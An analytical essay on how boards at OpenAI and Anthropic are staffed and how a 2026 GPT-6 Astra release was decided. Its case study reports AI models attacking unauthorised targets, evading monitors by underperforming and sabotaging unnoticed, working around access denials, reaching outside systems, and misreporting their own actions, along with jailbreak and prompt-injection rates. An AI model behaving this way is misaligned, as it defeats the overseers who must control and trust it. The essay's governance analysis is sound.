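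Kolter chairs the committee, which had four members in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The other three also sat on the OpenAI board. One was Nakasone, and Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) also lists D'Angelo as a member. The fourth is probably Seligman, whom OpenAI named as a member in 2024, when Altman still had a seat. With Christiano, the committee would have five members.

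The committee's strongest power comes from an agreement with California's attorney general. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes it as explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees.

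The committee is valuable partly because it gives OpenAI's two model specialists a vote. Suppose Kolter and Christiano both think a release is unsafe, everyone else initially disagrees, and each colleague recognises a sound argument with the probability p used earlier. On a committee of five that decides by majority, they would need to persuade one of the other three members, whereas on the Group's board, where they have no vote, they would need to persuade five of the nine directors.

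| Where the two specialists argue | Votes still needed | Succeed if p = 0.3 | Succeed if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | 1 of 3 | 66% | 97% |
| OpenAI Group's board | 5 of 9 | 10% | 90% |

The figures have the same faults as the earlier model. But when colleagues understand little, the gap between the committee and the board is so large that the committee's independence from the Group's board matters much more than the specialists' right to attend that board's meetings.

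Christiano is an unusually outspoken choice of director. On the day he announced his appointment, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave a rough personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Such a public statement is better evidence of independent thinking than most directors' biographies contain.

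His career also shows how small the pool of experts is. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), so he now oversees a former employer. He was one of the first trustees of the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI, so the center has lost some of his expertise to OpenAI's committee.

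### Anthropic's board, its committee and its trust

Anthropic has one board of seven. Its members are chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president, and five outsiders: Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Yasmin Razavi. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL on the filing for the company's share sale. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

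Anthropic said it appointed Narasimhan for his experience bringing more than 35 medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. That experience does not fit neatly into any of the four fields. Judging whether a clinical trial was good enough to show that a drug is safe is more like judging a model's test results than banking is. But medicines regulators tell drug companies what a trial must show, whereas AI developers still mostly decide for themselves what their tests must show.

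The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects. The trustees also advise the company's leaders.

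The Trust is the only one of these bodies with something like a published collective standard. In 2023 Anthropic described it as five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the 2026 prospectus presents the same list as an intention. On 21 October 2026 it had four members, and Kahn (2026) describes their backgrounds in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist.

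Three of the four subjects on the list are plainly covered. Christiano covered the fourth, AI safety, in 2023, but nobody on the Trust in October had made a career of it. Stubbs comes closest, since he uses AI in his research and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce AI-assisted work. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Anthropic had valued his background in law, governance and international affairs. The trustees choose their own successors, so they can fill the gap in AI safety, but nobody can require them to.

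At both companies, a senior executive helps choose the directors who oversee management. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, which appoints the Group's directors. Nasdaq exempts a company with a controlling shareholder from having a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Each executive has only one vote among several, and the Trust's four seats limit Amodei's influence further. Still, directors with little technical knowledge may well give weight to an executive's opinion of a technical candidate.

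Anthropic's arrangements for stopping a release are less explicit than OpenAI's. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that requires managers to leave such a decision to the board. A board can normally overrule its managers without a special provision, but only if it knows about the decision. Stokel-Walker also observes of OpenAI that having the legal right to intervene is different from using it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told him in discussing OpenAI that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it does not have to publish much. Anthropic has at least had to describe its governance in a public prospectus.

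### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Three other frontier developers belong to larger businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. Their directors have to know about much more than the four fields, so a collective standard for the whole board would be harder to meet and less informative about AI. At companies like these, it would make more sense to apply the standard to the committee that oversees AI.

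Alphabet's long-serving chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, so its board has more technical depth at the top than most. Alphabet relies heavily on its audit committee to oversee risk. Meta is the only one of the five companies with a standard for individual directors. The 2020 court order still requires each member of its privacy committee to understand privacy policies and compliance programmes. The order does not cover the dangers of a new AI model, so Meta could comply fully without having a director who can question a model tester.

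Founders also control most of the votes at all three companies, as they now do on general matters at Anthropic. Ordinary shareholders who thought a board knew too little about AI could complain, but they couldn't replace it.

### Placing 22 people in four fields

Published biographies contain enough information for a rough version of the earlier tables for OpenAI and Anthropic. The same rules apply to everyone. "Deep" means the person has spent years doing or leading specialist work in the field. Running or financing large businesses counts as deep commercial knowledge. "Some" means related experience, such as running a software or AI company (for the technical field) or dealing with regulators or serving in government (for policy). A dash means the biography mentions nothing relevant, though the person may still know something about the field.

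| OpenAI | Main background | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter* | heads machine learning at Carnegie Mellon | deep | some | – | – |
| Paul Christiano* | researcher on AI alignment and model tests | deep | – | some | – |
| Paul Nakasone* | led the National Security Agency | – | deep | some | – |
| Adam D'Angelo* | runs Quora, former technology chief of Facebook | some | – | – | deep |
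| Nicole Seligman* | litigator, former general counsel of Sony | – | some | deep | – |
| Bret Taylor | former co-head of Salesforce, runs an AI start-up | some | – | – | deep |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | cancer doctor, former head of the Gates Foundation | – | – | some | some |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | infrastructure investor | – | – | – | deep |
| David Vélez | founder of Nubank | – | – | some | deep |
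| Robin Vince | runs BNY, former risk chief at Goldman Sachs | – | – | some | deep |
| Sam Altman | chief executive of OpenAI | some | – | – | deep |

| Anthropic | Main background | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vas Narasimhan* | physician, runs Novartis | – | – | some | deep |
| Chris Liddell* | former White House official and finance chief of Microsoft | – | – | deep | deep |
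| Reed Hastings | co-founder of Netflix, trained in computer science | some | – | – | deep |
| Jay Kreps | engineer, co-founder of the data company Confluent | some | – | – | deep |
| Yasmin Razavi | technology investor | – | – | – | deep |
| Dario Amodei | chief executive, former research head at OpenAI | deep | – | – | deep |
| Daniela Amodei | president, former head of safety and policy at OpenAI | some | – | some | deep |
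| Neil Shah (trustee) | runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | – | – | some | – |
| Richard Fontaine (trustee) | runs a national security think tank | – | – | deep | – |
| Ben Bernanke (trustee) | former chair of the Federal Reserve | – | – | deep | some |
| Christopher Stubbs (trustee) | astrophysicist, advises the government on defence | some | – | some | – |

An asterisk marks a member of the safety committee. Seligman's membership is assumed from the 2024 list. The careers of the two Amodeis come from Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), and Ogunlesi's comes from OpenAI (2025).

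All 22 people have at least one dash, and 19 have one under security. If the individual standard is read literally, every body at both companies fails it. But the standard may require only a rating of 1, and no biography records the short course that could supply it. Vince, for example, may have taken a course on how testers draw abilities out of a model. The biographies therefore cannot show whether any of the 22 meets the individual standard.

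They do better with the collective standard, because deep knowledge usually takes a career, which leaves a public record. The next table counts only outside directors, whom the EU's banking guidelines also assess separately. The first figure is the number of members with deep knowledge, and the figure in brackets also includes those with some knowledge.

| Body | Outside members | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
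|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board | 8 | 0 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (5) | 5 (6) |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | 10 | 2 (4) | 1 (3) | 1 (6) | 5 (6) |
| OpenAI's safety committee | 5 | 2 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 (1) |
| Anthropic's board | 5 | 0 (2) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 5 (5) |
| Anthropic's safety committee | 2 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Anthropic's Trust | 4 | 0 (1) | 0 (0) | 2 (4) | 0 (1) |

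Of the bodies in the table, only OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee meet a collective standard that requires one member with deep knowledge of each field. The committee passes narrowly. It depends on Nakasone for security, D'Angelo for commercial knowledge and Seligman for policy, so it would fail if Seligman has left since 2024. The comparison is least fair to the Trust, because its job is to choose directors, which doesn't require a financier.

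Anthropic's safety committee has the clearest gap. Neither member's biography shows a technical or security background, so the two people who oversee model risk for the board would depend on executives or advisers to tell them whether a test was any good. With only two members, the committee also has nobody to break a tie. Counting Dario Amodei, the full board would have one member with deep technical knowledge, but the outside directors are meant to check his decisions. The board would still lack security expertise. Anthropic's chief information security officer can brief the directors, but an EU bank could not count that officer's knowledge as the outside directors' own.

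We can't tell from this evidence whether these boards meet a mixed standard, because we don't know whether each director meets the individual requirement. The collective requirement in the Dutch version is two members in each field who can hold their own with a specialist. If everyone marked "some" could do that, OpenAI Group's board would meet the collective requirement, and Anthropic's board would fall short only in security. OpenAI's safety committee would fall short only in commercial knowledge, arguably the field a safety committee needs least.

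Depending on how one word is read, the Group's board either has nobody with deep technical knowledge or meets the Dutch requirement in all four fields. It meets the requirement in security only because Seligman managed the fallout from the 2014 hacking of Sony, and handling the lawyers and the press after a break-in is a different skill from preventing one. Without that entry, the board fails again. Nakasone's rating is better supported, but he commanded people who attacked and defended networks, and his biography doesn't show how much of the work he could do himself.

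Biographies can also omit knowledge, because companies write them to announce an appointment and pick what suits the announcement. Hastings studied computer science decades ago, and nobody outside the company knows what he has read since. This assessment of Anthropic's committee could therefore be too harsh. But turning two dashes into the rating of 2 needed to question a model tester would take a great deal of private study, and the public record gives no reason to assume it.

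One of OpenAI's gaps, the lack of a model specialist among the Group's voting directors, is deliberate. The October 2025 restructuring made Kolter an observer on that board, and Christiano is one too. Aprill thinks it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when directors sit on both boards, and keeping the two specialists from voting protects them from that. But the two people who best understand the models therefore cannot vote on the Group's budgets or release dates.

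## A release decision, field by field

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after placing it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision to release GPT-6 Astra is the more useful test of what directors need to know, because OpenAI published a good deal of the evidence behind it, though almost nothing about what its directors did with that evidence.

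### What OpenAI knew and who decided

In July, AI agents running an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 18 August it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August and released Astra 27 days after the first warning.

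Under OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, an internal group of leaders that advises on safeguards receives two reports, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards. OpenAI's senior leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model, and may do so without the group. If the company followed this procedure, Sam Altman or his delegate approved Astra. The public posts say only that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient.

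The board's Safety and Security Committee could have stopped the release. In 2024, Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* described the committee's power to delay a launch, and the later agreement with California's attorney general made explicit its power to halt one. But the framework does not require the committee's approval. The committee receives "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports, so its members have to know which reports to demand.

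OpenAI's main posts about Astra, on 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, do not mention the committee or the board. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee met about Astra, read the two reports or only a summary, took outside advice, heard an objection or held a vote. It is also unclear who wrote the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). When Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the committee, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge the committee's part in the Astra release that way.

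### Test results and their limits

The technical question for a board was whether the tests showed that Astra, with its safeguards, would be safe enough when strangers used it.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous is easy to accept. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in attacking known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that its training data had included the answers. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, it escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

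The case for release needed evidence that certain things would not happen, which is harder to get. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that asked for help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, also describes a test by the company Gray Swan in which attackers who hid instructions in material Astra was reading succeeded 8.5% of the time.

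The first figure is per request and the second covers up to 15 attempts, so a board that compared them directly would badly misjudge one of them. A hurried director could easily mistake them for the same failure rate, since 100 − 91.5 is also 8.5. If each jailbreak were an independent attempt with an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 15 would succeed at least once about 74% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because attempts resemble one another and OpenAI runs further filters behind the model.

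The most striking result came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding equipment, which the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked it in 56% of tests according to the post of 1 September, and in 55.4% according to the system card. The launch post gives 48% for what looks like the same test. Different settings may explain the gap, and a director could reasonably ask whether they do. All three documents give 0% for Astra.

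How much a 0% result shows depends on how many times the testers ran the test. If they ran it 300 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The test also covered only two planted targets. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits, adding that an absence of failures does not establish reliability across settings. In another test in the card, Astra worked around low-stakes warnings, such as a denied-access message, in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

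Outside testing was less reassuring. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two sets of tests differ, so both results can be true.

OpenAI's release summary, *Safety overview* (2026), lists the most important limit fifth of seven points. Astra's written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of trouble, was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra otherwise broke restrictions less often than Sol.

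That point affects how far to trust the others, because if a model can hide poor effort, every low score for a dangerous ability is less certain. Every director needs to understand this, and that a 0% test result does not mean the behavior never happens. Otherwise, a board would see one drawback among several improvements and probably approve the release.

### Containment and access

On security, a board had to ask who could misuse Astra, what the model might do without permission, and how quickly the company could stop either. OpenAI addressed the first question by restricting access. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities.

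A director could easily confuse the safeguards on the public product with those inside the company. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But the attack began in an internal evaluation, so those safeguards did not protect Hugging Face. A director who asked only how the company would keep customers from misusing Astra would miss the risk from internal evaluations.

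OpenAI had also changed its internal rules by then. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an urgent alert, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule was tested later, on 20 September, when an agent in training that was meant to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

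The directors could not have known about this incident when Astra came out, and it may not have counted as the most urgent kind of alert. But they could have asked how long a stop had taken in a drill. Any director can understand the answer, but it takes a security specialist to judge whether 30 minutes is realistic at three in the morning and how much an agent could do in two hours. A board without a specialist would probably assume that the target matches what happens in practice.

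### Duties to governments and the public

On policy, the board had to ask whether OpenAI was keeping its promises and how much risk it could impose on people who had no say.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the meantime it paused some work on Astra and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

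It is debatable whether this kept the promise. OpenAI could say that the rule applied only from 1 September, when it concluded that Astra was Critical, or that the August controls were the new standard. A critic could reply that the framework also calls for additional safeguards on models forecast to reach the Critical level, and that writing the standard while developing the model defeats the purpose of a halt. A policy specialist would know to raise this, and would know which promises the law enforces, since OpenAI describes some of the framework's practices as going beyond legal requirements.

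Every director is responsible for the second half of the question. The framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no figure for "sufficiently". Directors who don't notice this may mistake a judgement about how much danger other people should bear for a test result.

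One clause could make that judgement harder. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly and doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI does not rely on this clause in its post of 1 September. Anthropic has a stricter procedure for a similar argument. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company's chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk other developers' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Directors and trustees would then have to assess a claim about competitors' models as well as Anthropic's.

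### The cost of delay

The commercial question was what another month would cost and whether OpenAI could afford it. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, a board ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. The model should show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash and pay. He treats 90 days as a stress test to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. If it would, the board's power to delay a release is much weaker than it seems.

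A board needs a commercial specialist mainly to separate late revenue from lost revenue. A month's delay loses the revenue from customers who sign a year's contract with a rival, but not from those who wait. Executives who want a release have a reason to count all of it as lost. A board that cannot tell the difference will overestimate the cost of delay, though it could underestimate that cost if it has promised lenders a release date.

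Some of the harm falls on people outside the company. Astra can help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, so a delay leaves those flaws open for longer. OpenAI expected its safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work at first.

### What all directors and some directors must know

OpenAI has not published any division of knowledge among its directors, so the one below is inferred from the Astra evidence. At least one director, and preferably two, need the knowledge in the middle column.

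| Field | Every director understands | A specialist director can | An adviser can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | why no failures in a test does not mean no risk, and why hidden poor effort weakens a good result | ask how many runs the testers made, at what settings, and which tests they left out | repeat the tests or try attacks that the company did not |
| Security | which safeguards protect the public product, which protect internal work, and how long a stop takes | judge whether the response time is realistic and what an escaped agent could reach | attack the controls and report how far the attack got |
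| Policy | which promises are legal duties, and who would suffer the harm | compare the company's rules with what it did | give an opinion on a doubtful clause |
| Commercial | what a delay costs and whether the company can survive it | separate late revenue from lost revenue | build or check the 90-day model |

The second column is short enough to teach in a few days, and almost none of it requires a computer science degree. A board could ask each director to explain it before voting. The third column takes a career to learn, at least in the technical and security rows.

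### Whether the fields can be separated

Directors can divide the work of examining a release, but each still votes on the whole of it. A simple calculation shows how the four fields affect that vote. Let C be the cost of waiting a month, H the harm if things go badly wrong, and d the amount by which a month's extra work would reduce the chance of that harm. Waiting is worthwhile if d × H exceeds C.

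Technical and security knowledge help directors estimate d, policy knowledge helps them estimate H, and commercial knowledge helps them estimate C. Suppose, with invented figures, that C is $1 billion and H is $200 billion. Waiting is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of harm by more than half a percentage point. If the testers think the reduction would be 0.2 points, waiting saves an expected $0.4 billion, which is less than C, so the board should release. If a security specialist then discovers that stopping an escaped agent takes hours, and raises the estimate to 1 point, the expected saving rises to $2 billion and the board should wait.

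The specialist's finding changes the decision only if the other directors understand it well enough to revise their own view of the balance. Even directors who accept every test result may vote differently, because they may disagree about questions no specialist can settle, such as which harms to count. A director who counts only the harm that would fall on the company, say 5% of the total, would need a reduction of 10 percentage points before agreeing to wait.

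Nobody can estimate d accurately enough for this formula to decide the matter, and a number in a board paper may look more certain than it is. The formula is more useful for working out what a director's position implies about d. The board can ask a director who favours release whether she believes another month would reduce the risk by less than half a point, and why.

By restricting Astra's most dangerous abilities to a few testers, OpenAI could sell the model while avoiding part of the risk. A board often chooses among several versions of a release, and comparing them takes knowledge from all four fields at once.

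### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

The second decision shows how closely the fields can overlap. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

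The new model was also more persistent. Customers want this because a persistent model finishes difficult jobs, but persistence can lead it to carry on when it should stop and ask. A commercial director might therefore see a test result as an improvement while a safety specialist sees the same result as a fault, and Jain herself described a trade-off.

*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to researchers' concerns and does not mention the board. Executives may have made the decision alone, or the committee may have pressed for it in private. In either case, the company showed that it could give up a planned launch. Holding back this model was probably easier than holding back the first Astra, because customers already had a capable product and OpenAI had just paused much of its work on its most powerful models. The delay is therefore weak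 evidence of what would happen if the chief executive wanted a release and the committee did not.

### Applying the standards to the Astra vote

Four points from the Astra evidence show what each type of board would probably have caught. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has shown such boards the evidence.

| Point | Basics for every director | One specialist per field | Both | Lay directors with an adviser |
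|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect score might come from answers seen in training | unlikely | likely | likely | likely, if the adviser sees the test |
| A result of 0% is not a guarantee | likely | the specialist only | likely | if the adviser mentions it |
| Harder monitoring weakens the other results | possible | the specialist only | likely | if the adviser mentions it |
| Risk to outsiders has to be weighed against delay | likely | each director sees a part | likely | without the adviser's vote |

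An individual standard works best for the last point, the vote itself, and worst for noticing what the papers leave out. Directors with only the basics could ask good questions about the tests in front of them, but they would not know that a different kind of simulation might give a less comforting result.

A collective standard would have put someone on the board who knew that. OpenAI's committee seems to have met a light version of this standard, since its chair, Zico Kolter, is a specialist in model testing. But Christiano announced his appointment six days after the release, so Kolter was probably the only such specialist when the committee could still have stopped it. On a committee of four that decides by majority, one specialist who wanted to halt the release would need two of the other three votes. In the earlier persuasion model, the specialist would win those votes about 22% of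 the time if the other members understand little (p = 0.3) and 78% if they understand a good deal (p = 0.7). Christiano's vote would raise these figures to the 66% and 97% calculated earlier.

The mixed standard comes out best, as it did in the voting model, but it has a weakness that the table doesn't show. It helps directors use information better but doesn't ensure that they receive it. If the committee saw only a summary like the public one, even an excellent board might have spent too much time on the improvements and too little on how much harder the model had become to monitor.

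Advisers could have helped with that. Under the framework, the internal advisory group may seek an independent expert's opinion but doesn't have to, and the opinion goes to a group that executives appoint. A committee that wanted its own view of Astra would have had to find an evaluator, agree on access and read the findings within 27 days, or delay the launch. The UK institute's simulations show what an outsider can add, but they would have helped a board only if it had directors who could see that the finding raised doubts about the company's own 0% and were willing to vote on those doubts.
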